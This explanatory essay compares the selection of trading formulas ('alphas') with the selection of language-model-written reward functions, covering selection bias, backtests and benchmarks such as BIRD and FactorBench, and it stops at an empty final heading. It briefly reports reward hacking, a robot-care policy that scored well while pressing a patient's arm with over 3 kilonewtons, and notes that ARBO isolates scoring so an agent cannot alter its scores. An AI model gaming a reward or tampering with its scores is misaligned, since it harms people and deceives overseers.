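# Choosing among machine-generated reward functions: what alpha mining in finance teaches about spurious candidates

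## Trading signals, reward functions and the problem of picking the best of many

Quantitative trading means buying and selling stocks and other assets by rules that a computer can follow. Firms that do this use computers to search for formulas that predict, even weakly, which prices will rise. Kakushadze (2016), in *101 Formulaic Alphas*, put the number of such formulas in the hundreds of thousands or even millions, and described most of them as weak and short-lived. Anyone who tests that many formulas on old prices will find some that fit by chance. Traders expect this, and both they and finance researchers have developed statistical methods for deciding which formulas to keep.

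Some AI researchers now face a similar problem. A model that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a rule that gives it points for what it does. Writing a good one by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers now use language models, which can write dozens of them. The researchers test each one and keep whichever scores best. Like traders looking at a formula with a good record, they then have to work out whether it is good or just got lucky.

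### Alphas, and how traders score them

Traders call a predictive formula an alpha, or sometimes a factor or a signal. It takes the data available up to a given day and returns one number for each stock, with a higher number meaning a higher expected return. (Academics use "alpha" in a narrower sense.) Kakushadze published 101 of them, all belonging to the trading firm WorldQuant and 80 of them in live use at the time. One of the simplest is this:

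`(close - open) / ((high - low) + 0.001)`

Open and close are the first and last prices of the day, and high and low are its extremes. A stock that opens at $100, moves between $99 and $104 and closes at $103 gains $3 over a range of $5, so its score is about 0.6. A stock that opens at its high and closes at its low scores about −1. The 0.001 only prevents division by zero on a day when the price never moves. A trader using this alpha buys the high scorers the next day, expecting the rise to continue, a pattern known as momentum. Many other alphas assume the opposite, that a stock that has just risen will give back some of the gain. Both explanations sound sensible, so sounding sensible is not a good reason to trust an alpha.

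Traders evaluate alphas on historical data with a backtest. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines a backtest as a historical simulation of a strategy. The simulation applies the strategy's rule to past prices and adds up the profits and losses it would have made. The paper separates in-sample results, which come from data the researcher used to design the strategy, from out-of-sample results, which come from data not used in the design. Choosing the best of a thousand alphas by their backtests counts as design, even if nobody changed the formulas.

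One common score is the information coefficient, or IC. For each day, the researcher correlates the alpha's scores across all the stocks with the returns that followed, then averages over days. *FactorBench* (Wang and Ventre, 2026), a benchmark for automated alpha searches, uses the return over the next 20 trading days. An IC of 1 would mean perfect foresight, and 0 means no information. Real values are close to 0. *Navigating the Alpha Jungle* (Shi, Duan and Li, 2025) gives an IC above 0.02 as an example of the threshold for adding a formula to its collection. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (Tu, Xiang and Huang, 2026) reports ICs of 0.03 to 0.04 for whole pools of alphas combined. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in returns. That can still be profitable if a trader applies it to hundreds of stocks day after day, but over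 any short period the noise is much larger than the signal.

The IC doesn't measure how much profits fluctuate. The Sharpe ratio accounts for this by dividing the average return above that of a safe asset, such as a government note, by the standard deviation of those excess returns. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) calls it the dominant metric for judging investment skill. Traders convert a daily ratio to a yearly one by multiplying it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. A strategy that earns an average of 0.05% a day above the safe asset's return, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, has a daily ratio of 0.1 and a yearly ratio of about 1.6. Kakushadze's 101 alphas had a median yearly ratio of 2.2 between 2010 and 2013, before trading costs.

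A Sharpe ratio is only a rough estimate, though. For a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, the formula that Bailey and colleagues use gives a standard error of about 1 on a yearly ratio measured over one year. So about one in six such strategies will show a ratio above 1 after a year by luck. Four years of data only halve the error.

### Rewards, policies and fitness

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. The model being trained is called the policy, although strictly the policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. After the policy acts, the reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. After enough rounds the policy becomes good at earning reward, but the algorithm doesn't check whether the reward was sensible.

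A language model's reward function can be a few lines of code. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) trained a small model on grade-school maths problems. Their fixed rewards gave 3 points for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags and 3 more for the correct number. They deducted 1.5 points for a wrong answer and 2.5 for an unreadable one, and gave partial credit for a near miss. A larger language model then wrote 50 more reward functions as Python programs. For each one, they started a new training run of the small model with that function added to the fixed rewards.

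They ranked the 50 reward functions by how well the trained models scored on a fixed set of problems. The score was F1, which combines how often the model's answers are right with how many of the questions it gets right. Ranking by the points the models earned would have been little use, since a reward function that gives points for anything would win. The score by which the designer judges a trained policy is called the policy's fitness.

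Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the best reward need not be the fitness itself. They put a simulated agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving some value to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and measured how much fitness the agent built up over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Rewards that gave a positive value for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly. Many rewards beat the best one that ignored thirst, even when the value for being hungry could be chosen freely, and all of them penalised thirst. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that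 the agent kept drinking and didn't eat enough.

So the designer's problem is to find the reward that makes a good teacher for this particular learner, which may look quite unlike the goal. Researchers call this the reward design problem, and it fits on one line:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, 𝒜<sub>M</sub>(*R*) is the policy produced by training in the environment *M* under a reward *R*, *F* is the fitness of that policy, and 𝔼 is the average over all sources of randomness. The best reward is the one whose trained policy has the highest expected fitness. The notation comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-design methods by a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic. Singh and colleagues' version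 averages over many environments and counts the fitness an agent gathers while it is still learning.

The formula is awkward to apply because someone has to run the training step in the middle. Reading a reward function's code doesn't reliably reveal what a policy will learn from it. The Bird's-Eye comparison shows one real round in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that must press a button. All eight passed the checks for coding errors, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

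The 𝔼 is also a problem because it is an average, which can only be estimated from a limited number of training runs. Each run starts from random numbers set by a seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce different policies. Ahmadi and colleagues retrained with their best combination of rewards on three seeds and got an F1 of 0.785 with a spread of 0.013. If other rewards are about as noisy, two candidates trained once each that score 0.01 apart are effectively tied.

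### Why the best score of many is too high

Suppose 1,024 people forecast whether the market will rise or fall in each of the next ten months, each by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all ten right is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024, so on average one forecaster has a perfect record and another ten miss only once. To an investor who hears only about the perfect forecaster, the record looks far too good to be luck, but that forecaster's next call still has only a 50% chance of being right.

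Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud that relies on the same arithmetic. A manager e-mails a long list of investors, telling half of them that the market will go up and the other half that it will go down. After a month he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. If he starts with 1,024 investors, one of them is certain to have received ten correct forecasts in a row after ten months. Bailey and colleagues think a manager does something similar when he publishes his best backtest without disclosing the failed ones. They add that most people who present overfitted backtests probably believe in them.

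Statisticians call the effect selection bias. The highest of many scores overstates, on average, how good the winner is, because luck helped it to the top. This happens even when each forecaster's record is counted correctly. The error comes from picking the highest record and reading it as though it were the only one.

Some real candidates do have skill, so suppose that 24 of the 1,024 forecasters are right 60% of the time, which would be a valuable talent, while the other 1,000 still toss coins. On average, the coin-tossers produce 0.98 perfect records and the talented forecasters produce 0.15. A perfect record therefore belongs to a talented forecaster about 13% of the time, and the best estimate of its owner's accuracy on the next call is 51%. Picking the top scorer improves on the 2% chance of finding talent by picking at random, but by much less than a score of ten out of ten would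 suggest.

The gap between the best candidate's score and its true merit widens as the number of candidates grows and as the scores get noisier. Bailey and colleagues give a formula for the expected top score among *N* worthless strategies. The same reasoning applies outside markets. If fifty equally good reward functions get one training run each, noise in the scores will still put one of them first.

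### The two searches side by side

| | Alpha mining | Reward search |
|---|---|---|
| What a candidate is | A formula that scores every stock each day | A reward function, usually a short program |
| What scores it | A backtest on past prices, giving an IC or a Sharpe ratio | The fitness of a policy trained under it |
| What the true goal is | Profit on future trades, after costs | The behaviour the designer wants, including in situations the evaluation left out |
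| Where new data comes from | Mostly from waiting | New seeds, test questions or simulated environments, at the price of more computing |

In both columns the score stands in for the goal. Wang and Ventre call the score that guides an alpha search only an intermediate proxy, and that description also applies to fitness. Some of the differences between the columns favour the AI researcher. Wang and Ventre split their price data by date, with 2017 to 2021 for finding alphas, 2022 and 2023 for choosing among them, and 2024 and 2025 for the final test. Once somebody has used those last two years to make a choice, they can no longer serve as a final test, and another two years of prices take two years to arrive. Someone testing reward functions can start a run with a new seed the same day. But extra seeds only average out the luck of training, so they can't correct for test questions that measure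 the wrong thing.

Trials take much more computing time for reward functions than for trading signals. One FactorBench method that derives new formulas from old ones completes a search in about eight minutes on a single graphics processor. Ahmadi and colleagues needed roughly 40 hours on one for their 50 rewards. A safeguard that requires thousands of extra trials may therefore be practical for a trader but not for them.

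More fundamentally, the AI researcher's choice is harder because a policy changes in response to its reward, while past prices stay the same whatever formula a trader runs over them. Training pushes the policy toward anything that earns reward, including loopholes. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a policy gets a high reward, or a high evaluation score, without the behaviour the designer intended. In a simulated care task in *A Bird's-Eye View*, a robot was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. One policy trained on a machine-written reward scored well on the benchmark's own measure, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. That score had little to do with luck, so a correction for luck would not have caught the problem.

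Almost no published work has directly tested which of finance's safeguards still work when the candidates are reward functions, so much of the answer has to be argued from how each method works and what it assumes. Mistakes also have different consequences in the two fields. A fund that picks an alpha that only looked good by chance loses money and will see the loss in its accounts sooner or later, whereas a developer who picks a bad reward trains a model toward the wrong behaviour and may see only a high score.

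## Generating candidate formulas and candidate rewards

How much of a winning score is luck depends partly on how the candidates were generated. A search that keeps adjusting formulas that already scored well gets extra chances to fit noise. According to *Decoding Stock Market with Quant Alphas* (2017), machines now mine the trading formulas, and people mostly write the mining algorithms.

### Writing formulas from a grammar

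An automated search for alphas starts from a grammar, which lists the building blocks and the rules for joining them. Tu and colleagues use six fields (the opening, high, low and closing prices, the trading volume, and the day's volume-weighted average price), 14 constants, five window lengths from 10 to 50 days, and 36 operators. Some operators do arithmetic, while others rank the stocks against one another or summarise recent days, as a moving average does. This gives 61 tokens in total, and a formula can be at most 20 tokens long.

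They write formulas in reverse Polish notation, which puts each operator after the values it works on and so needs no brackets:

`close close 20 Ref Div`

Here `Ref` takes the second `close` and the 20, and returns the closing price 20 trading days ago. `Div` then divides today's close by that older price, so a stock that has risen 10% scores 1.1. The notation lets a program write a formula one token at a time and check at each step which tokens are still legal.

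Even this small grammar allows roughly 10<sup>28</sup> legal formulas. At 1,000 formulas every six minutes, a good speed for a current system, trying them all would take around 10<sup>20</sup> years. The count overstates the number of different ideas, though. For example, the close divided by the open always differs by exactly 1 from the day's gain divided by the open, so the two formulas rank stocks identically. In *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, a survey of the field, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the space of formulas redundant for this kind of reason, and sparse because most legal formulas are economically implausible, unstable or impossible to trade on.

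### Deciding where to look

Genetic programming scores an initial set of random formulas and makes new ones from the high scorers, either by changing a part at random or by swapping parts between two formulas. Suppose one formula is today's close divided by the close 20 days ago, and the other is today's volume divided by its 20-day average. Swapping the denominators gives a price divided by an average volume, which is valid but hard to interpret. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *FactorMiner* that genetic programming can be slow because it mostly rearranges symbols without regard to how the formula behaves.

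AlphaGen, a system from 2023, uses reinforcement learning instead. Its policy writes formulas one token at a time, and the reward is a measure of predictive power such as the IC. Alpha mining of this kind therefore has its own noisy reward function, and the policy learns to write formulas that scored well on old prices, including those that did so by chance.

Tu and colleagues' own miner uses a GFlowNet, a type of model that learns to sample formulas in proportion to their scores, so it produces a variety of good formulas rather than settling on one. The miner keeps a pool of at most 50 formulas and adds a new one only if its IC is high enough and its correlation with every formula already in the pool is at most 0.3. It ignores the sign of the IC, since a formula that reliably predicts backwards is useful once reversed.

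The newest generators are language-model agents. In FactorMiner, the agent reads notes from earlier rounds, writes a batch of formulas using more than 60 operators, tests them and updates the notes. The notes list patterns that have worked and patterns to avoid, such as the gap between a stock's closing price and its volume-weighted average price. The formula library already had several versions of that pattern, and new ones kept correlating with them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 96 candidates (60%) passed an IC threshold of 0.02 when the agent had its notes, compared with 32 (20%) when it didn't. More of the passing candidates were redundant when the agent had notes, so the advantage in usable new formulas was smaller, about 43 to 18.

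Wang and colleagues also compared generators under the same admission rules. They took 40 formulas from each, chosen on 2024 data for an index of mid-sized Chinese companies, and measured how well those formulas predicted returns in 2025. Random formulas had an average IC of 0.027, genetic programming 0.060, an earlier language-model agent called AlphaAgent 0.059, and FactorMiner 0.083. These ICs are for returns over the next ten minutes, so they aren't comparable with ICs for 20-day returns. When they merged each set of 40 into a single signal, giving more weight to formulas with higher ICs in 2024, the random set reached 0.120, AlphaAgent's 0.119 and FactorMiner's 0.151. The more sophisticated generators produced better individual formulas, but random formulas were not so far behind once dozens were combined.

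Traders normally use alphas in combination. *Decoding Stock Market with Quant Alphas* says that a typical mined alpha is too weak to cover its own trading costs, so traders blend large numbers of them into one "mega-alpha". That helps explain why firms keep so many. In WorldQuant's *The Age of Prediction*, the firm's founder recalls starting with a single alpha and writes that "my firm will soon pass 6 million alphas". WorldQuant says it has more than 1,100 employees, which would be thousands of alphas for each of them, too many to review by hand.

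### One round of a reward search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that splits a reward search into five stages: generation, verification, policy training, evaluation and selection. The button-pressing robot arm from the previous section is a good example of all five. That search used Eureka, a method Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Eureka gave a language model a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, but withheld the environment's original reward function. The model wrote eight reward functions in Python. Such functions are mostly weighted sums, and the terms here included one each for reaching a button, pressing it and keeping centred on it.

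BIRD next verified only that the code parses, runs for one step of the simulation and returns finite numbers, and all eight functions passed. Eureka then trained a separate policy on each function for a million steps, using the same learning algorithm so that only the reward differed.

Eureka evaluated each trained policy by measuring how often it pressed the button, which gave the success rates of 0% to 89%. It then selected the best reward, A, and dropped the other seven. Next, it showed the language model how each term of A had changed during training, which is more informative than the success rate alone. For instance, if the pressing term stays near zero throughout, the arm probably never reached the button. The model used this feedback to write a revised reward, A′, and the next round began.

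Other methods change one or more of these stages. Because training takes the most compute, some try to filter out bad rewards beforehand. CARD stores recordings of earlier attempts and rejects a new reward if it doesn't score the successes above the failures. A similar check in BIRD required each reward to give a scripted expert more points than a policy acting at random. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Apparently language models rarely write rewards that are so obviously wrong. The difficult cases are rewards that correctly score an expert above a beginner but still fail to train a policy to expert level.

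The methods also differ in how they evaluate candidates. Eureka uses the benchmark's own score, which exists only if someone has already written a program that detects success. RDA, a 2026 method, uses a vision-language model to rate from images how much of the task the robot completed. This makes the search possible on tasks with no ready-made score, but it adds the model's rating errors to the noise from training.

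### From genetic programming to agents

Genetic programming, which is also used in alpha mining, was one of the first methods for reward search. Singh and colleagues had earlier tried every reward on a grid. In 2010 Niekum, Barto and Spector instead used genetic programming to search over reward functions written as small programs, altering the expressions directly. This allowed many more kinds of reward, but it needed many evaluations, each of which required training an agent.

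Eureka kept the evolutionary loop and replaced the random alterations with a language model that can read the environment's code. Its successors differ mostly in what they keep from earlier rounds. Eureka builds each new batch from the best reward of the previous one. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2E* that if a whole batch is worse than the one before, the search continues from the worse result. Their system keeps the five best rewards found so far and uses the language model in three roles: looking for unusual designs, making cautious repairs to the current best reward, and combining parts of two good ones. Each round has 16 candidates, and the share going to unusual designs shrinks as the search goes on.

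In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) drop the fixed rule for choosing which past results to use. They first examined a tree search over rewards and found that 77% of its 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Those training runs used as much compute as the others but contributed nothing to the search. In their own system, ARBO, an agent has access to the full record, including failed rewards and error messages, and decides what to read before writing the next batch. The program that trains and scores the policies runs outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't alter a score or run extra tests.

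ARBO reached an average success rate of 92% on ten tasks with a pair of simulated robot hands, compared with 79% for Eureka, the best of the five other methods. Each method had 128 candidates per task. These are the highest scores each search found, with one training run per candidate, so they all probably benefit from some luck. Li and colleagues did retrain the winning rewards on five new seeds. ARBO's agent also reads much more than Eureka does, about 177,000 tokens per candidate compared with 4,000, although training still accounts for most of the cost.

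A few projects search over other parts of training in the same way. In DiscoPOP (2024), a language model wrote candidate loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, for training other language models on human preferences. DiscoRL (2025) used the experience of many agents to learn a reinforcement-learning update rule, which determines how a policy changes after it receives rewards. Each of these candidates affects everything later trained with it, so picking one that scored well by chance could do more harm.

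### Which search methods work better

Papers that introduce a reward-search method usually test it in their own setting, with their own language model and training code. The BIRD team reran six published methods on 21 robotics tasks under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, except for CARD, which trains far fewer by design. The team repeated every search with five or ten seeds.

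REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and generates new ones from the better ones, did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the other. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the margin of error, even though papers introducing new methods tend to report beating the previous ones.

The team then took 30 individual design choices and switched each one on separately, on nine tasks with five seeds. Only four clearly helped:

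- judging each reward by the saved version of the policy that earned the most from it, which may not be the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by whether the policy succeeded at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

Giving the model tips on reward design or keeping a population of 16 rewards had no clear benefit. One of the four successes could be a fluke, because even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% confidence intervals would show an apparent improvement in 0.75 of them on average.

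Finally, the team ran a small search over search methods. They began with RDA, changed one choice or a few linked choices at a time, and scored each version on four tasks. They stopped at the 24th version, which beat RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. That version was the best of 24 on the tasks that guided the search, so the 0.21 is probably somewhat too high. The results on other tasks are more convincing. The team named the winner ERA-U and made a second version, ERA-S, by changing only how it ranks candidates. These two took the top two places across all 21 tasks. They stayed there when the team excluded the four tasks used in the search, and also when it excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development, which a trader would call an out-of-sample test. The last step of the search changed several things at once, including the amount of training, so we can't tell how much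 each contributed.

The BIRD team takes this as a reason to search more widely. They cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods built on human intuition. Many choices they expected to work did not, but a modest amount of trial and error produced the two best methods in the comparison. They expect a longer search to find better ones.

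Their other results suggest that the gains fall off quickly, at least within a single reward search. CARD used about a tenth as much training as the others and did worse, but by less than the team had expected. Later rounds added less than early ones, probably because the language model was mostly adjusting the weights in a sum. The team also divided 80 candidates in different ways, from a single batch to rounds of decreasing or increasing size, and the average success rate hardly changed. Feedback between rounds helped on some harder tasks. With only 16 candidates, a single batch gave the worst results on three tasks out of ten.

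So the case for width seems stronger for the design of the search than for the number of rewards in each run. It also depends on the score measuring the right thing, a point the team makes after watching videos of high-scoring robots that moved in bizarre ways.

### Fractions of a second against hours

Testing a candidate is much faster in alpha mining than in reward design. FactorMiner takes about a fifth of a second to compute one formula on a graphics processor, and about six minutes to evaluate 1,000 candidates. Yu and colleagues list resource-intensive backtesting among the field's main problems, and a realistic simulation of trades and fees takes more work than computing an IC. But alpha miners can still test thousands of formulas in an afternoon.

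In Li and colleagues' experiments, testing one candidate reward took from 9 minutes for the traffic lights at a single junction to 134 minutes for a pair of robot hands handling a kettle. FactorMiner could evaluate about 22,000 formulas in the time needed to test one kettle reward. A full search of 128 kettle rewards needs 286 hours of training, or 12 days if run one at a time. Each search of 40 policies for BIRD's two humanoid-robot tasks took about 24 hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip.

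This is why reward searches try tens or hundreds of candidates, while a trading firm can hold millions of formulas. A researcher who can do only 40 training runs will also be tempted to use them to test 40 different rewards once each, and then can't tell how much of each score came from the random seed.

Language-model agents bring the two fields a bit closer together, because a model has to write every formula before anyone can test it. In *AlphaSchema*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried 1,280 trading ideas per run of their system. That is ten times as many as in Li and colleagues' largest reward searches, but very few for a firm like WorldQuant.

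### Limits the designer can set

The simplest way to shrink the search space before a search starts is to limit formula length. Cutting Tu and colleagues' maximum from 20 tokens to 10 would reduce the number of legal formulas from about 10<sup>28</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The smaller space is still too large to search exhaustively, so the limit matters mainly because short formulas have fewer adjustable parts with which to fit noise. But it may also rule out a real pattern that takes 15 tokens to express.

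Reward designers face a similar trade-off. Some earlier systems fixed the terms of the reward in advance and searched only for good weights. This takes fewer trials, but it can't discover a term that nobody thought of. A search over Python functions can find such terms. LIMEN, a 2026 system, keeps the best program at each level of complexity, so a long program doesn't automatically replace a shorter one that scores slightly lower.

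In practice, language models use only a small part of that freedom. The BIRD team measured the distance between the machine-written rewards and the ones supplied with the benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards favour the same behaviour. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the winning rewards, against 0.65 for random ones. It didn't shrink over five rounds, and it had almost no correlation with the score. A designer therefore can't skip the training runs and pick the reward that looks most like an expert's. Because the range is narrow, 40 candidates from one model may also contain far fewer than 40 separate ideas.

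A third option is to require a plain-language rationale before testing anything. Economists often recommend this as a guard against chance findings, and AlphaSchema builds it into the search. Each candidate starts as a plan with five parts: a market event, the context in which it matters, up to three supporting conditions, the direction in which prices should move, and the form of the output. One plan might be that when a price breaks out of its recent range on high volume, it will keep moving in the same direction. A language model then turns the plan into code.

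This makes the candidates easier to understand, but it still leaves a very large number of them. Yi and colleagues supply 140 components, which combine into about 700 million plans. They set no rules about which components make sense together, and the system writes a fast and a slow version of each plan and keeps whichever scores better. A search over this many plans can find a plausible-sounding one for almost any pattern in past prices.

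BIRD tested something similar for rewards by asking the language model to describe its intention alongside the code. This had no clear effect across the nine tasks in the ablation, although the team kept it in both ERA methods. But the experiment measured whether the description raised scores, and the purpose of a rationale is to reduce false discoveries. For that, the designer has to use the rationale to make a prediction before the test, such as the direction of a price move or the behaviour that a reward should produce, and then reject any high-scoring candidate that does something else.

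## How many mined trading signals hold up on new data

Papers on alpha mining usually test one new method on data its inventors chose, so their results are hard to compare. For FactorBench, Wang and Ventre ran nine mining methods on the same kind of data from five stock markets: the United States, Hong Kong, mainland China, Britain and Japan. The nine included genetic programming, three methods based on reinforcement learning or guided search, two generative models and three language-model agents. Each method ran three times on each market. The 135 runs produced 4,914 formulas and short programs. About 96% of these worked on enough days to be evaluated.

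### Nine mining methods on five markets

Wang and Ventre measured each formula's IC separately in the training years, the validation years and the test period, which ended in October 2025. They fixed each formula's direction using the training years, so a formula that later predicted in the wrong direction got a negative IC.

The methods that optimized the training score most aggressively had the largest drops in IC on later data. Genetic programming, reinforcement learning and the generative models often had much higher ICs in training, but they lost much of that advantage by the validation years and generally didn't regain it in the test period. The language-model agents' ICs fell less, mainly because they were lower in training, and their later ICs were no better than those of the other methods. All three agents also received validation scores as feedback while they searched, so only the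 test period was new to every method.

Wang and Ventre subtracted each formula's test IC from its training IC and found widespread losses in Hong Kong, China and Britain, but some methods held up or improved in the United States and Japan.

They then merged the formulas from each run into one signal, as a trader would. The nine methods' signals had test ICs between 0.003 and 0.025, averaged over the five markets. They also merged 71 of Kakushadze's 101 formulas, leaving out those that needed industry data. The resulting signal had an IC of 0.024, higher than eight of the nine mined signals, even though the formulas were already public when the benchmark's training period began in 2017.

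The one mined signal that scored higher came from R&D-Agent, a language-model agent. Wang and Ventre checked how much of each signal came from five well-known patterns, such as momentum and volatility. When they removed those patterns, the IC of R&D-Agent's signal fell from 0.025 to 0.001, while the IC of Kakushadze's formulas barely changed. The agent seems to have mostly rediscovered patterns that traders already knew.

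Portfolios that only bought stocks made money with every method, but such portfolios also gain when the whole market rises. A stricter test buys the highest-scoring stocks and bets against the lowest-scoring ones in equal amounts. On this test, yearly Sharpe ratios after costs ranged from −0.09 to 0.68, and Kakushadze's formulas scored 0.32, lower than six of the nine methods. No family of methods was consistently best across the tests. The portfolio returns may be too high, because Wang and Ventre used fixed lists of companies, which could have left out some that dropped out of an index.

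Developers of new miners also report some fading. *FactorEngine* (2026) found that every set of formulas it tested on large Chinese companies lost some predictive power over time, although one of its own sets recovered after 2021. Yi and colleagues compared AlphaSchema's formulas with Alpha158, a standard reference library, using a rank-based IC averaged over the previous year. AlphaSchema scored higher on all but one of 467 days, but its lead shrank from 0.022 at the end of 2024 to 0.013 at the end of 2025.

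### Backtests compared with later results

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 algorithms from Quantopian, a company that set out to build a hedge fund from algorithms written by members of the public. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later results ran from June 2015 to February 2016, according to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. Individual measures of backtest performance explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in later performance. For annual returns the correlation was negative, so algorithms with higher backtest returns tended to have slightly lower returns later.

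The short follow-up is part of the reason the backtests explained so little. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from eight months of returns has a standard error of about 1.2. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the backtests had measured them perfectly, the backtests would still explain only about 14% of the variation in eight months of results. With the ordinary noise of a five-year backtest, the figure drops to about 8%. The observed 1 to 2% is lower than noise alone would suggest, but there was no reason to expect a high number. Quantopian required at least six months of new data before it would use an algorithm, a minimum that Wiecki himself called "rather arbitrary".

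### Published signals and signals mined in bulk

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 signals from published studies. Compared with the period each study had analyzed, returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that data mining could explain, since it includes anything else that weakened the signals in those years. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the signals from the published papers.

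These signals faded but kept a good part of their returns. One possible reason is that economists had chosen them with some theory in mind, and editors and referees had checked the work. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) tested this by comparing about 200 published signals with signals that nobody had thought about.

The researchers had a program generate about 29,000 ratios from 242 variables, nearly all from company accounts, by dividing one variable by another or the change in one by last year's value of another. For each ratio, they simulated buying shares in the tenth of companies at one extreme and betting against the tenth at the other. They compared the ratios with each published signal over the years covered by its original study, and kept those with a t-statistic above 2 or below −2. A t-statistic is the average return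 divided by its standard error, and a worthless signal has one above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. Around 6,000 ratios passed for each published signal.

After the original samples ended, the published signals kept 53% of their returns and the mined ratios kept 51%. Having a theory behind a signal didn't seem to help. For 36 of the published signals, the original paper had argued that the extra return was a reward for taking risk, which ought to make it last. Those signals kept only about 29% of their returns, compared with 58% for the others, though with so few signals the difference could be chance. One of the 36, based on how much real estate a company owns, was supported by an elaborate mathematical model of the economy but earned just 0.01% a month between 2005 and 2022.

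That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to screen out chance findings by asking for a rationale, although the economists in these studies could look at the returns before choosing an explanation.

The kind of data made a much bigger difference. Chen and colleagues also mined ticker symbols, for example by buying companies whose ticker starts with A and betting against those with Q as the second letter. Of the 3,160 portfolios built this way, the ones that passed the same test earned about zero afterwards.

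Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, tested a bulk-mining strategy that an investor could have followed at the time. They built 136,000 portfolios from accounting ratios, past returns and tickers. Each year from 1983, they used only the previous 20 years of data to estimate each portfolio's Sharpe ratio, corrected for luck (by shrinkage, which the next section explains), and held the top 1% for a year. This earned 5.70% a year, compared with 5.88% for published signals. The published signals had a better Sharpe ratio, 2.03 against 1.46, but researchers had picked many of them after seeing the returns used in the comparison.

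Taking the 1% with the highest past Sharpe ratios worked just as well, earning 5.72%. Selection bias had made the scores too high, but the ranking was still useful. Among the ticker portfolios, for instance, the extreme groups had past returns of up to 4% a year, all due to luck. The luck-corrected forecasts for those groups were almost exactly zero, and no ticker portfolio was in the top 1%.

### Why signals fade

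Chen and colleagues split the decline of a signal into two parts. For a signal with a positive return in the original sample, it comes to:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{decline}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{\varepsilon} \mid \text{selected}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\mu \mid \text{selected}\right]$$

Here ε̄ is the luck in the signal's original average return, and Δμ is the later change in its true expected return, which is negative if the signal weakens. The first term is selection bias, which shows up as soon as the original sample ends. It explains the whole decline for the ticker portfolios. The second term covers real changes, including those that traders cause by using the signal.

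McLean told Fortune (2012) that investors read about a strategy and trade on it, which moves prices closer to what the companies are worth and leaves less profit for the next person. Suppose a signal picks out stocks that trade at $98 and usually reach $100 within a month. If enough traders buy as soon as the signal appears, the price jumps to $99.50, and anyone who buys after that gains only 50 cents, even though the signal still correctly identifies underpriced stocks.

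Some of McLean and Pontiff's other results fit this explanation. Returns were higher in stocks that are volatile or hard to trade, where exploiting a signal is riskier and costs more. Returns also fell further after publication for signals that had higher returns originally. Those signals would attract traders most, but they are also the most likely to have been lucky, so this result doesn't separate the effect of trading from luck.

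Markets also change for reasons unrelated to any particular paper. The top 1% of Chen and Dim's portfolios earned 8.17% a year up to 2005 and 2.03% from then until 2020. They think the main reason is the internet. Before it, most investors had to get company accounts by post, so prices were slow to reflect them. They point out that returns also fell for the top 5% and top 10%, which include thousands of strategies. Many of these probably never appeared in a journal, so academic publication can't easily explain the fall.

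Chen and colleagues found something similar for published signals. They estimated the effects of the sample ending and of the year 2004 jointly. For signals without a risk-based explanation, the end of the sample made almost no difference, while returns after 2004 were lower by about 60% of their original level. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest luck played a fairly small part in the decline of published signals. The effects of traders and technology are also hard to separate, because cheaper data affects prices by letting more people trade on it.

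This matters for reward search because statistical corrections only account for luck. Trading signals can also weaken because rival traders exploit them, which has no direct counterpart for reward functions. But conditions can still change, for example when a developer picks a reward function using one model or simulator and then trains with a different one.

### How many published signals are false

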